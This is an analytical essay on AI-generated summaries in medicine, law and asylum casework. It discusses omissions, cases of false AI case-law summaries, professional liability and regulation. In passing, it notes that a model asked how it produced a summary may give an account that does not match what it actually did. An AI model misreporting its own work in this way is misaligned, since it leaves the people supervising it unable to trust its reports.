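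The 19 questions also gave the physicians a list of facts to look for, which a doctor on a ward usually lacks. If the summary didn't answer a question, the physician knew at once that something was missing and could open the record. The study is therefore weak evidence about omissions that nobody asks about.

The summaries followed a template of important items in a heart failure history. A template is a simple partial remedy, because a blank beside "Allergies" is much easier to notice than a missing sentence about penicillin. It works only for items that someone thought to include.

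### When a summary saves time

A summary saves time only if reading and checking it takes less time than reading the source:

$$t_{\text{summary}} + t_{\text{check}} < t_{\text{source}}$$

If the reader checks for omissions by reading the whole source, *t*<sub>check</sub> is at least as large as *t*<sub>source</sub>, so the summary can't save any time. If the reader only follows links, at *t*<sub>link</sub> each, the condition limits the number of claims, *n*, that are worth checking:

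$$n < \frac{t_{\text{source}} - t_{\text{summary}}}{t_{\text{link}}}$$

Clinicians needed seven minutes to read the short primary care record. If reading the summary takes one minute and checking each claim's link takes 30 seconds, checking 12 claims uses up the six minutes saved.

The median emergency chart of 58,662 words would take about 244 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Suppose its summary takes two minutes to read and contains 60 facts, which is about the average at Mount Sinai. The table compares the total times, using the shares of sentences that Bedi's software marked in consultations (29%) and in records for discharge summaries (66%).

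| How the reader checks | Short record | Long record | Would it find omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every link | 7 minutes | 32 minutes | Only near a linked passage |
| Reads the sentences marked as possible omissions | 3 minutes | 162 minutes | Most |
| Reads the whole record as well | 8 minutes | 246 minutes | Yes, if careful |
| *Reads the record without a summary* | *7 minutes* | *244 minutes* | |

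For the long record, following links saves three and a half hours but reveals few omissions. Reading the marked sentences would reveal most omissions, but it would take 162 minutes, which no emergency physician has. *From Process to Evidence* cites a similar idea in law, the "verification-value paradox", in which verifying AI output often takes up most of the time saved by using AI.

Random checks don't reliably reveal omissions in an individual file. A lawyer who reads a random tenth of the pages has a one in ten chance of seeing a fact that appears on only one page. Sampling can still estimate a tool's error rate across many files, as in the Home Office checks, so *From Process to Evidence* seems too pessimistic in arguing that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents.

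One objection is that nobody reads for 244 minutes anyway. Silberlust and colleagues cite estimates that outpatient clinicians spend close to 80 minutes a day on chart review, or about four minutes a visit for a doctor who has 20 visits a day. The alternative to a summary is often a hurried skim, which also misses things. A doctor with four minutes might well learn more from a summary and a look at the allergy list. The break-even condition doesn't test this, because it compares the summary with a full reading. That would take a trial that gives doctors with and without a summary the same few minutes and counts the important facts each group misses.

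### Uses that remain sensible

*From Process to Evidence* gives a lawyer five options when checking is expensive:

- decline the task
- work without the tool
- use the tool only for parts of the task that she can check
- verify everything, even if that means redoing the work
- verify what she can and accept the remaining risk

Using the tool only for parts that can be checked, or accepting some risk, is likely to save time. How much risk is acceptable depends on the decision. The same omission can be acceptable in an internal note that helps a lawyer plan the week but unacceptable in a settlement offer.

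One of the safest uses of a summary is to find documents to read in full. If a summary points to a deposition in which a witness discusses a missed payment, the lawyer reads that testimony and relies on it instead of the summary. But the summary may omit a second deposition on the same point. The omission matters little if she needs only one good example, but it is a serious problem if she has to find every witness who contradicts her client.

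Summaries are also fairly safe for refreshing the memory of someone who knows the file, at least while that memory is recent. They are fairly safe for answering a fixed list of questions too, provided the reader opens the record wherever the summary has no answer.

The riskiest way to use a summary is to treat the absence of a fact as evidence that there was nothing to report. When a summary mentions a penicillin reaction, a doctor can confirm it by following one link to the chart. No link can confirm that the chart records no reaction, so the doctor has to check the allergy list and ask the patient before prescribing penicillin.

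## Accountability of lawyers, judges and public authorities

When a professional relies on a faulty summary, causal responsibility, accountability and liability may fall on three different people. Causal responsibility lies with whoever caused the error. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask, and liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty.

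In *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2026), Elden appealed to Britain's First-tier Tribunal over about £211,000 of tax. His accountants missed so many deadlines that the tax authority, HMRC, asked the tribunal to strike out the appeal, which would have ended it without a hearing on the tax itself. In reply, the accountants filed a skeleton argument (a written outline of a party's case) that summarised five earlier rulings. The judge found that they had used AI to produce the summaries and had not checked them carefully enough.

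| | Who | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The accountants | They used AI to write the summaries and filed them with errors |
| Accountability | The accountants, but at first Elden | The firm did not speak for itself at the hearing, so Elden had to pass on its answers |
| Penalty | Elden | He stood to lose the appeal, and the judge's new rules on checking applied to his next skeleton argument |

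Elden had not contributed to the document. He could try to sue the accountants, but he would have to prove a loss, and the judge let his appeal continue, partly because he attended the hearing and promised to meet future deadlines. The judge found that the lack of care amounted to professional incompetence by any regulated person or firm involved. But the missed deadlines, rather than the summaries, had put the appeal at risk, and HMRC had applied to strike it out because of them eight months before the hearing.

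### Real cases with false summaries

The judge found three of the five summaries wrong or misleading. All three rulings exist.

| Ruling | The accountants' summary | What the ruling was about |
|---|---|---|
| *Atlantic Electronics* | Delay alone does not justify a strike-out, and tribunals should usually try other measures first | Whether to admit extra evidence from two witnesses in a VAT fraud appeal |
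| *Hok* | HMRC applied for a strike-out, but the tribunal held that ending an arguable appeal "should not be done lightly" | Whether a tribunal can cancel penalties for late payroll returns because they are unfair |
| *Leeds City Council* | The tribunal must weigh a party's failings against the effect of denying a hearing on the merits | Whether HMRC could claim its legal costs four working days late |

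Looking up the case names would have caught only one of these errors, the wrong year for *Hok*. Checking that a case exists can catch an invented one, but it can't establish what a real case decided.

Some false summaries are quick to expose by opening the ruling. The first page of *Hok* lists its subjects, all about payroll penalties. The summary of *Leeds City Council* is harder to expose, because the judge in that case did treat proportionality and fairness as central. Someone who searched the ruling for "proportionality" would find it and might stop there. The judge in Elden's case read all 11 pages before calling the summary misleading.

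The accountants at first defended the summaries by arguing that court decisions are public record, so citing one can't amount to providing false material. But a summary of a real case can still be false. After seeing a draft of the judge's decision in November 2025, they still maintained that the summaries were accurate. In December they withdrew the summaries of *Hok* and *Atlantic Electronics* and blamed an editor who had put the wrong case names on text about another ruling, *Biguzzi v Rank Leisure*. The judge was not convinced, because HMRC was not involved in *Biguzzi*, so a swapped name would not explain a sentence about HMRC applying for a strike-out.

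For the main hearing, the judge ordered that the next skeleton argument include the full text of every ruling it cites, direct quotations with paragraph numbers, and a short account of what each case is about and why it is relevant. Anyone who contributes must also sign a statement identifying the summaries and facts they checked. These requirements should make a false summary much easier to catch, but they will not reveal a ruling that helps HMRC if the skeleton argument omits it. An exact quotation can also mislead if it comes from a passage where an appeal court describes reasoning it goes on to reject.

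### A lawyer's duties for a summary someone else wrote

The main American guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024. It is advisory, but most US states base their own rules on the model rules it interprets. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the model rules apply to AI errors.

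Competence requires lawyers to understand the benefits and risks of the technology they use. Opinion 512 gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and found the summaries accurate, a full manual review of the rest may be unnecessary.

That is sensible for a company buying a business with 500 leases, which might otherwise read only some of them. But a small test can easily miss a common error. If a tool leaves out an important exception in one contract in ten, a test on ten contracts will find no such omission about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The lawyer also has to notice the omissions in the test, which even careful reviewers often fail to do. When a client is suing over a single contract, the lawyer has no good reason to leave it unread.

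Lawyers are answerable for work they delegate because they have a duty to supervise it. In the leading English ruling, *Ayinde* (June 2025), the High Court dealt with two cases in which lawyers had relied on false citations. In one, a solicitor had filed research that his client had done with the help of AI. Of its 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and some of the real cases did not support the arguments they were cited for.

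In the passages of *Ayinde* that the First-tier Tribunal quoted in Elden's case, the High Court said that lawyers must check AI research, whether they did it themselves or are relying on someone else's. It compared this duty to that of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure that everyone complies, and warned that courts would ask whether they had.

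*Ayinde* concerned legal research, but its reasoning extends to summaries of evidence, where the authoritative source is the witness statement or transcript rather than a database of judgments. The comparison with a trainee works less well for summaries. A supervisor can ask a trainee which pages she skipped and expect a useful answer, but a model asked the same question may generate an account that doesn't match how it produced the summary.

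Specialised tools still need supervision. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* cites *Cork v Smith* as proof that relying on AI with poor supervision is dangerous even when a firm has a system designed for legal work. The Bar Standards Board issued newer guidance for barristers' chambers in May 2026.

The duty of candour forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement to a court. Restrepo and colleagues argue that a lawyer who unknowingly files an AI error has usually failed in competence or diligence. The lawyer breaches the duty of candour by pressing the point after learning of the error or receiving strong notice of it. This is why courts heavily punish misconduct that follows a warning. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known American case, the lawyers kept vouching for invented rulings after the judge had questioned them. Elden's accountants are not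 subject to American lawyers' rules, but they behaved in the same way when they insisted for weeks that the summaries were accurate.

The candour rule is harder to apply to omissions. American lawyers must disclose a controlling ruling against their client that the other side hasn't cited, but only if they know about it. A lawyer who reads an AI summary of the case law that omits the ruling doesn't know it exists. Opinion 512 addresses this by including missing controlling authority among the errors lawyers should look for before they file.

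Confidentiality matters more for summaries than for most legal research. A lawyer can research a point by asking an abstract question, but summarising a client's file usually means giving the file to the tool. Opinion 512 advises lawyers to get the client's informed consent before entering such information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and says a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Removing names and other details beforehand protects the client, but it can also remove facts the summary needs.

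### Misdescribed evidence and claims by clients

Published cases about lawyers' AI errors are mostly about citations. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's running list, reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October. This count is a poor guide to how often lawyers file bad summaries of evidence, because an opponent or judge can look up a citation in a minute but has to read the witness statement to discover that a summary misdescribes it.

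A few rulings deal more directly with evidence. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) reports a 2026 immigration tribunal ruling about a witness's letter that ChatGPT had translated. The tribunal considered how much weight to give the letter and what lawyers should check before filing one like it. A translation raises much the same problem as a summary, because a judge who cannot read the original has to trust the new text.

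A client who loses money because of a faulty summary can sue the lawyer for negligence. According to Restrepo and colleagues, the client has to prove a breach of the standard of care, causation and damages. Suppose a lawyer used the faulty summary of the software contract described earlier to advise the retailer, which then settled a £900,000 claim for £120,000. Reading only the summary of such an important contract would probably be a breach. The retailer would still have to show that it would have refused the settlement if it had known about the exceptions to the cap, and that it could have recovered more. If the supplier could have paid only £300,000, the loss would be closer to £180,000 than £780,000.

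No court appears to have published a ruling on a client's claim of this kind. This is only weak evidence that such losses are rare, because a client may never learn that an exception existed, and lawyers' insurers often settle claims privately.

Restrepo and colleagues also argue that AI errors are foreseeable because they can calculate the step at which a simplified model of an LLM's attention mechanism switches from sound law to fabrication. They chose the numbers that represent each kind of text, so the calculation is weak evidence of when a commercial tool will fail. A court doesn't need it to find that errors were foreseeable, because a lawyer can hardly claim otherwise after *Mata* and the warnings that followed it.

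### A judge who used AI summaries

In the First-tier Tribunal case *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall explained how AI helped him with a decision, which judges rarely do. Eleven taxpayers were appealing over tax on gains made through offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. Before the main hearing, they asked the tribunal to order HMRC to disclose five categories of documents. McNall decided that request in August 2025 and included a section on his use of AI in the decision.

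The judge had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which judges can access through their secure system. He used it mainly to summarise the documents, and not for legal research. The decision lists five documents that he considered: the taxpayers' application, HMRC's response, and three further rounds of argument.

McNall thought the matter suited AI for several reasons. It was a separate question about managing the case, and both sides had agreed that he could decide it without a hearing. Their positions were entirely in writing. He had heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest.

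The judge treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not publish them, describe how he had checked them or say whether he had looked for omissions. He noted that judges don't generally have to describe their preparatory work, but thought it right to do so in the first decision he had used AI for. He said that he alone had weighed the arguments and was responsible for the decision.

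The decision gives some reason to believe him. He rejected the taxpayers' request for HMRC's internal documents and its correspondence with foreign tax authorities, but ordered a further search for other records. For some of the letters, he chose a compromise that neither side had proposed. He also noticed that the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. It would be hard to write such a decision without engaging with the arguments, though this doesn't prove that the summaries were complete.

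The parties were also well placed to spot an omission because they had written the submissions. If a summary had dropped one of their arguments, they could have seen that the decision ignored it and sought permission to appeal. In *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, a barrister's comment on the case, McGurk (2025) expects litigants to argue that they are also entitled to see the summaries and learn how the judge checked them.

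### Two American orders with AI errors

In October 2025, two US federal judges acknowledged in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used AI in preparing orders that contained serious errors. Grassley had asked them to explain. Both judges had already withdrawn the orders.

An opinion by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey in a shareholder lawsuit contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of real cases, errors similar to those Elden's accountants had made. Neals explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission.

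The other order, by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. It is more relevant to summaries because a law clerk had used an AI tool, Perplexity, to draw together information from the court's public file on the case. The order named parties who were not in the lawsuit and relied on declarations that were not in the record.

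| | McNall's decision | Wingate's order |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | The judge | A law clerk |
| Purpose | To summarise the parties' documents | To draw together information from the case file |
| Checking | The judge checked the summaries before relying on them | The draft went out before its final review |
| Disclosure | In the decision itself | Three months later, in reply to a senator |

The purposes were similar, so the important differences were in checking and disclosure. Anyone who compared the draft with the list of parties would have noticed some of the clerk's errors. Wingate's only causal role was releasing the draft without reviewing it, but he was accountable for all of it because it was his order. Neither judge had to compensate anyone, and US judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings. Congress and the lawyers who spotted the errors held the judges accountable.

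### What judges' guidance allows

Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in December 2023 and revised twice in 2025, describes AI as potentially useful for summarising, provided that the judge makes sure the summary is accurate, but does not recommend it for legal research. American judges seem to use AI differently, since research was the most common use among respondents to the December 2025 survey of federal judges.

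Interim guidance for the US federal courts, from July 2025, is more general. It allows judges and staff to use AI but warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. Users should independently verify its output and consider whether to disclose their use of it. Each court can set its own policy, so litigants in neighbouring districts may get different treatment. Some courts have stricter requirements for lawyers than the guidance has for judges. Restrepo and colleagues report that the Northern District of Texas requires lawyers to disclose the use of generative AI on the first page of a brief.

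Neither country's guidance distinguishes, as McNall does, between written arguments and cases that depend on someone's honesty. British judges may already be using AI in the second kind of case. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges have had training in using a restricted version of Copilot to produce case outlines and summaries, while the backlog of asylum appeals has nearly doubled in a year. Asylum appeals often depend on whether the judge believes the claimant, so a small detail missing from a summary, such as a date the claimant gave consistently in two interviews, can matter a great deal.

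The tool can also comment on how fully a draft ruling deals with the evidence and arguments, and point out omissions. This could be a useful extra check, but models miss so many omissions that a judge should not assume a draft is complete because the tool found none.

### A caseworker who reads the summary instead of the interview

Public authorities have duties that apply whether or not they use AI. An official must consider all the relevant material, give reasons where the law requires them, and follow a fair procedure. In asylum cases, courts apply these duties strictly because a wrong refusal can send someone back to torture.

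In an invented example, a woman explains at her asylum interview that police detained her in 2021 and came back to her parents' house to look for her in 2023. The language model's summary of the interview includes the detention but not the later visit. A caseworker reads only the summary and refuses her claim because the police no longer seem interested in her.

The caseworker has failed to consider relevant material, even though the model processed the whole transcript, because the duty to consider it belongs to the official. If the summary also contained the false claim that the police had never returned, the refusal would also rest on an error of fact.

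The refusal letter might still look well reasoned, but it does not mention the second visit, and courts expect an asylum decision to show that the official properly considered every factor in the claimant's favour. The woman can notice the omission but can't tell whether the caseworker read about the visit and thought it unimportant, or never knew of it. She has no reason to ask if she doesn't know that a summary exists.

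The procedure was also arguably unfair, because she could have corrected the summary in a minute if someone had shown it to her. But if the caseworker had also read the transcript and addressed the 2023 visit in the letter, the faulty summary would have done no harm. The lawfulness of the decision therefore depends heavily on what the caseworker read, which an outsider can rarely find out.

Fabrications are easier to trace. RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026), relaying a report in *The Guardian*, describes a British decision that refused asylum to a woman and child from Morocco and cited a document AI had invented. The article doesn't identify the tool. Because the decision cited the document, someone could look for it and find that it did not exist.

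### The legal opinion on the asylum tool

In February 2026 three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, applied these duties to the Home Office's interview summaries and to a second AI tool, which searches and summarises policy information about claimants' home countries. The campaign group Open Rights Group published the barristers' advice in March as *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026).

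Their firmest conclusion is that claimants have a right to know that AI is being used, to know how, and to receive the summaries, so failing to inform them is likely to be unlawful. Most of their other conclusions depend on facts they did not have:

- If caseworkers rely on summaries instead of the full record, there is a significant risk that they will overlook relevant evidence or decide on the basis of factual errors.
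- If the Home Office does not properly test the tools' accuracy, bias and effect on decisions, and consider alternatives, it risks breaching its duty to make reasonable inquiries.
- If a summary contains inaccurate personal data, or claimants can't see and correct it, the Home Office breaches data protection law. An exemption for immigration control exists, but the barristers could not see how it would apply.

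They saw no legal problem with using AI summaries if the caseworker also properly considers all the original material. From what they knew, caseworkers were not handing their decisions over to a machine.

Campaigners have described the opinion more broadly than this. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for politicians, report that it concluded the tools are likely unlawful. The Open Rights Group says that, according to the opinion, failing to follow the government's *AI Playbook*, a guide for departments, is likely to be unlawful. The barristers treat the *Playbook* as relevant to what is reasonable and fair, but think the Home Office is unlikely to have a direct legal duty to follow all of it. People who had every chance to read this long document still overstated it, so the problem is not unique to LLMs.

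The opinion is careful, but a campaign group that opposes the tools commissioned it, and the Home Office's lawyers might well disagree. The barristers also wrote it before the summary tool went into general use.

### The government's reply

The Home Office's main answer is that people decide the claims. In April 2026 Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding. Quality checks on decisions cover whether the caseworker considered every document submitted to support the claim. In October, according to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson added that caseworkers can't use the tools in isolation.

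If caseworkers follow that rule, it addresses much of the barristers' concern about overlooked evidence. But they may not always follow it, and the pilot's time savings suggest some skimming. Alsherif and Deen also object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against its source, which is a different task from reading the evidence. A caseworker could read a 50-page transcript on Monday, return to the summary on Thursday and not notice that it omits the second police visit.

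The Home Office could gather better evidence fairly cheaply by having its system record whether a caseworker opened the transcript and for how long, and by having reviewers compare a sample of refusals with the full interviews. The barristers were not satisfied that adequate technical measures or audits of this kind existed.

The reply is weaker on the wider duty to investigate the tools. According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office confirmed that it had not followed the *Playbook*'s principles and explained this partly by saying that the tools began as pilot projects. It has no plans for an independent audit. Its case for efficiency also needs updating. EIN reports the campaigners' calculation that monthly asylum decisions fell by about 42% after the tool's launch in April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing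 or the mix of cases could explain these changes, so they don't show that the tool slows anyone down. But it is hard to assume, given these figures, that the minutes saved in the pilot have shortened the queue.

No court appears to have ruled on the tool's lawfulness by late October 2026. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports the campaigners' view that the opinion opens the way for claimants to bring challenges, but claimants who don't know about the summary are unlikely to bring one. Claimants who appeal against a refusal usually ask a tribunal to consider their claim afresh, and the tribunal can correct the result without examining the summary. An inspection may come sooner than a judgment. The borders inspector was considering topics for the following year and had already found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the two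 tools varied.

### Whether to tell people and show them the summary

The Home Office told a member of the public that it would not inform claimants because the summary is an additional aid and caseworkers still have to review the full transcript. This argument has some merit, because officials often make private notes and fairness doesn't normally require them to show these to the person concerned. Claimants also receive a decision with reasons, which they can challenge.

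Caseworkers write their own notes after reading the evidence, whereas an AI summary can replace that reading. The claimant is the best available person to check the summary. She may not know which facts matter in law, but she was at the interview and is likely to notice if the summary omits an arrest or a death in the family.

Telling her about the summary without showing it to her would achieve much less. A notice that "AI may assist with your claim" would let her ask for the document under data protection law, but wouldn't show her any errors in it. In the tax case, by contrast, McNall told the parties about the summaries without showing them, but they could compare his published decision with their own submissions. Showing them the summaries before the decision would still have let them correct an omission without an appeal.

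If summaries were disclosed, many claimants would need a translation, some would need a lawyer's help, and disputes over wording could delay decisions. A claimant's approval of a summary might also be used against her if she later remembers something it left out. The Home Office could reduce that risk by making clear that the interview record remains the evidence and that failing to correct the summary doesn't count against anyone.

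The extra work would probably be modest because, as Illingworth points out, claimants can already correct the record of their interview. The Home Office could send the summary with that record before the caseworker decides.

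## Liability when a clinical summary harms a patient

Anna Reid, an invented patient, goes to a hospital clinic with a chest infection. Her chart holds about 400 notes. One, from 2006, records that she nearly died after a penicillin injection, but nobody copied this to her allergy list, which is blank. The hospital's AI tool summarises only the 30 most recent notes, so it never receives the 2006 note. Its summary covers her asthma, blood pressure and current drugs, but doesn't mention allergies. The doctor reads the summary, doesn't ask about allergies and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The record system's allergy warning depends on the blank list, so it doesn't appear. Reid's airway swells, her brain gets too little oxygen, and she can no longer work.

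To win compensation for negligence, Reid has to prove that whoever she sues owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her damage that the law compensates. She could sue the doctor, the hospital, the tool's developer or all three.

### The doctor's duty and breach

A doctor's duty of care is easy to establish. Doctors owe it to every patient they treat, and using software doesn't transfer it to anyone else.

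English courts decide breach by asking whether a responsible body of doctors would accept what the doctor did, and whether that view has a logical basis. US states vary, but most compare the doctor with a reasonably competent physician in the same field. Reid's doctor would probably lose under either test. Asking about allergies before prescribing penicillin takes a few seconds, and medical students learn to do it. The summary hardly matters here, because a doctor who had skimmed the chart and not asked would be just as negligent.

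The case is harder if Reid arrives alone, feverish and too confused to answer. No court would expect the doctor to read 400 notes before treating her. But a blank allergy list doesn't mean a patient has no allergies, and searching the chart for "penicillin" takes less than a minute, so a court could well expect a search.

Official guidance may also influence the court. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders from NHS England and the UK's medical device regulator, states that users remain responsible for validating what these tools generate before relying on it. The letter concerns tools that listen to consultations, but Reid's lawyer would probably cite it anyway. Taken literally, though, validating a chart summary means reading the chart. Nobody has time to do that, so the requirement is poor evidence of what competent doctors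 do.

### Negligent with the summary or without it

The standard of care changes as medical practice changes. At present, a doctor probably takes more legal risk by relying on a summary than by ignoring it. Suppose that by 2030 a tool can read all 400 notes and find buried allergies far more often than a doctor who has four minutes. A doctor who ignores that tool and misses the 2006 note might then be negligent.

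The English test would protect a doctor who works without summaries as long as a responsible body of doctors still did the same. Using the tool and not using it could both be acceptable for years.

American courts have occasionally required a precaution before the medical profession adopted it. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held eye specialists negligent for not giving a young patient a pressure test for glaucoma, although specialists didn't routinely test people under 40. The court stressed that the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Few other courts have followed that ruling. A summary is also not harmless in the same way, because it can mislead the doctor who reads it. A patient who argues that a doctor should have used a summary would also need evidence that doctors miss fewer important facts with one than with a quick skim.

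### Whether more care would have prevented the injury

For causation, a court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. The answer depends heavily on which failure Reid alleges:

| Alleged failure | With proper care | Causation |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor didn't ask about allergies | Reid describes the reaction and gets a different antibiotic | Easy to prove |
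| The doctor didn't search the chart | A search for "penicillin" finds the 2006 note | Fairly easy, unless the note contains only a brand name |
| The doctor read the summary instead of skimming the notes | Four minutes of skimming probably misses a note from 2006 | Hard to prove |
| The tool gave no sign that it had left out 370 notes | A warning might have prompted the doctor to ask | Uncertain |

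Reid's lawyer should therefore focus on the missing question and the missing search. Blaming the doctor for trusting a summary is easier to rebut, even though it sounds more damning, because the defence can reply that an ordinary skim would have missed the note too.

Uncertainty about causation can decide the whole claim. Suppose experts agree that a careful review would have had a 40% chance of finding the note. An English court would find causation unproved and award nothing, but at 60% it would award full compensation. Some US states compensate patients for losing a chance of a better outcome, so a court there might award 40% of a $2 million loss, or $800,000.

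When a summary omits an allergy, it is unusually easy to show that the omission affected the doctor's decision, because almost any doctor who knew about the allergy would have chosen another drug. If the summary had instead omitted a radiologist's remark that a spot was "possibly scarring", the doctor could plausibly testify that reading it would have changed nothing, and that testimony, though self-serving, would be hard to disprove.

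Damage is straightforward to prove because Reid has a brain injury and has lost her income. If a nurse had spotted the mistake before Reid took the first tablet, Reid would have had no claim worth bringing, even though the summary and the doctor's conduct would have been the same.

### Proving what the summary left out

Reid has to prove that a fact was missing from the summary the doctor saw, but the hospital may not have kept that summary, as at UCLA. A patient harmed by a false sentence in a signed note can at least point to the sentence.

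The summary's exact wording matters because a doctor who read the false statement "No known allergies" would have a better excuse than one whose summary didn't mention allergies. Months later, a doctor could honestly misremember which of the two they had read.

Generating the summary again won't settle the question, because the second summary may differ from the first, as often happened at Mount Sinai. Reid's chart also now contains recent notes about her reaction to amoxicillin, so a new summary would very likely mention the allergy. An expert would need the chart as it stood that morning, the same instructions and the same version of the model, which the developer may have retired.

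A hospital could avoid most of this by saving each summary with the time, the model version and a list of the notes it covered. This record would take up only a few kilobytes, and it would show that the tool never received the 2006 note. Record systems usually log which notes a user opens, so the hospital can probably show that the doctor didn't open it either.

*Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, points out that Medicare rules require whoever is responsible for a patient's care to review and sign entries in the record. The signature identifies the physician responsible for a scribe's note, but a chart summary that never enters the record needs no signature, so the rule doesn't identify who is responsible for it.

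### The hospital that chose and configured the tool

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, though many American hospital doctors are independent contractors. A hospital can also be negligent itself. Reid could argue that the hospital limited the tool to 30 notes without testing what this left out, and didn't warn its doctors.

The hospital's best defence is that it trained doctors to ask about allergies every time and told them how little of the chart the tool reads. That defence would look much weaker if managers had also shortened appointments because the summaries saved time.

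In England, Reid could sue the hospital trust. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that liability may fall on the trust if nobody can establish that another party is liable, or if a supplier has too little insurance cover. This is because the trust has a non-delegable duty to its patients, one it can't pass to a contractor. The trust could still try to recover the money from the supplier, so the guidance recommends contracts that set out who is liable for what. It also warns hospitals to consider the legal effect of customising a tool, such as by writing their own templates. A hospital's choice of which notes a summary covers seems at least as significant.

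### Chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health service for veterans, let clinicians use AI without most of the records that a case like Reid's would need. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) examined two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff may enter patient information into both. They had shared 135 prompts through one internal app, of which 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising.

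The VA classed its AI scribe as "high-impact", a federal category that requires testing before use, continuing monitoring and human oversight. It didn't class its chat tools that way, although staff used them for similar work. The VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised the user's own responsibility. The inspectors called this comparison flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text. The inspectors are right, and the difference is especially important for omissions, because a search of Reid's chart for "penicillin" would return the 2006 note, but a summary may leave it out.

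The VA had no way to identify which records staff had written with AI. The inspectors searched its safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. That is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI. A safety manager could easily file Reid's case as a drug reaction and never learn about the summary.

Some changes began after VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preliminary warning in January. The VA added patient-safety staff to one of its AI committees and planned a category for AI in safety reports. It has also agreed, in one case only "in principle", to the June review's three recommendations:

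- define which clinical uses of the chat tools it permits, and who oversees them
- consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools
- monitor AI risks through its existing safety programmes and train staff to report them

The target date for all three is April 2027. The inspectors state that their findings don't define a standard of care or establish legal liability, but an injured patient's lawyer might still use the review to show that the VA knew about the risk.

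The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to review interview transcripts and documents, then confirmed that its output was faithful to the sources. That kind of check catches false statements much better than omissions.

### Where regulators put summarising tools

Neither Reid nor her doctor can assume that a regulator has tested the tool. Medical device law requires safety evidence for many products, but American and British regulators do not apply it to most software that only summarises.

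The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its position in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued on January 29. Decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions without directing them.
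4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they needn't rely primarily on the software.

A tool that summarises written notes easily meets the first two conditions, and the guidance lists patient summaries among the functions that meet the third. The fourth is harder to meet, and for it the FDA recommends that software show the professional what is unknown, including missing input data. Reid's summary didn't indicate that it covered only 30 of 400 notes, so the doctor couldn't properly review its basis. But the guidance isn't binding, and a developer could argue that a summary without a recommendation has no basis to review.

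The FDA thinks software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review it and automation bias gets worse under pressure. In the FDA's March briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official added that an acute-care setting alone doesn't make software a device, and that an LLM tool can meet the fourth condition if it enables enough review. A summary tool for routine clinic visits is therefore probably not a device, but one that a company sells for choosing emergency drugs could be.

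This may change, but probably not soon. The FDA asked for comments by October 19 on a discussion paper about how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. New rules for devices also might not cover plain summaries.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) made a similar distinction on July 29. Under its guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only summarises a consultation for the clinician to review is not a medical device. Neither is a voice product that drafts a discharge letter using information from the patient's electronic record, which is the example closest to Reid's tool. The guidance doesn't cover software that summarises charts without a voice function.

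Whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker claims for it. In an MHRA example, one of two identical scribes is a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't help if the advertising implies the opposite. The MHRA also ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk, and expects manufacturers to try safer design first. By that reasoning, displaying "allergies not checked" is better than no warning, but it would be safer to include the allergy list and search old notes for reactions.

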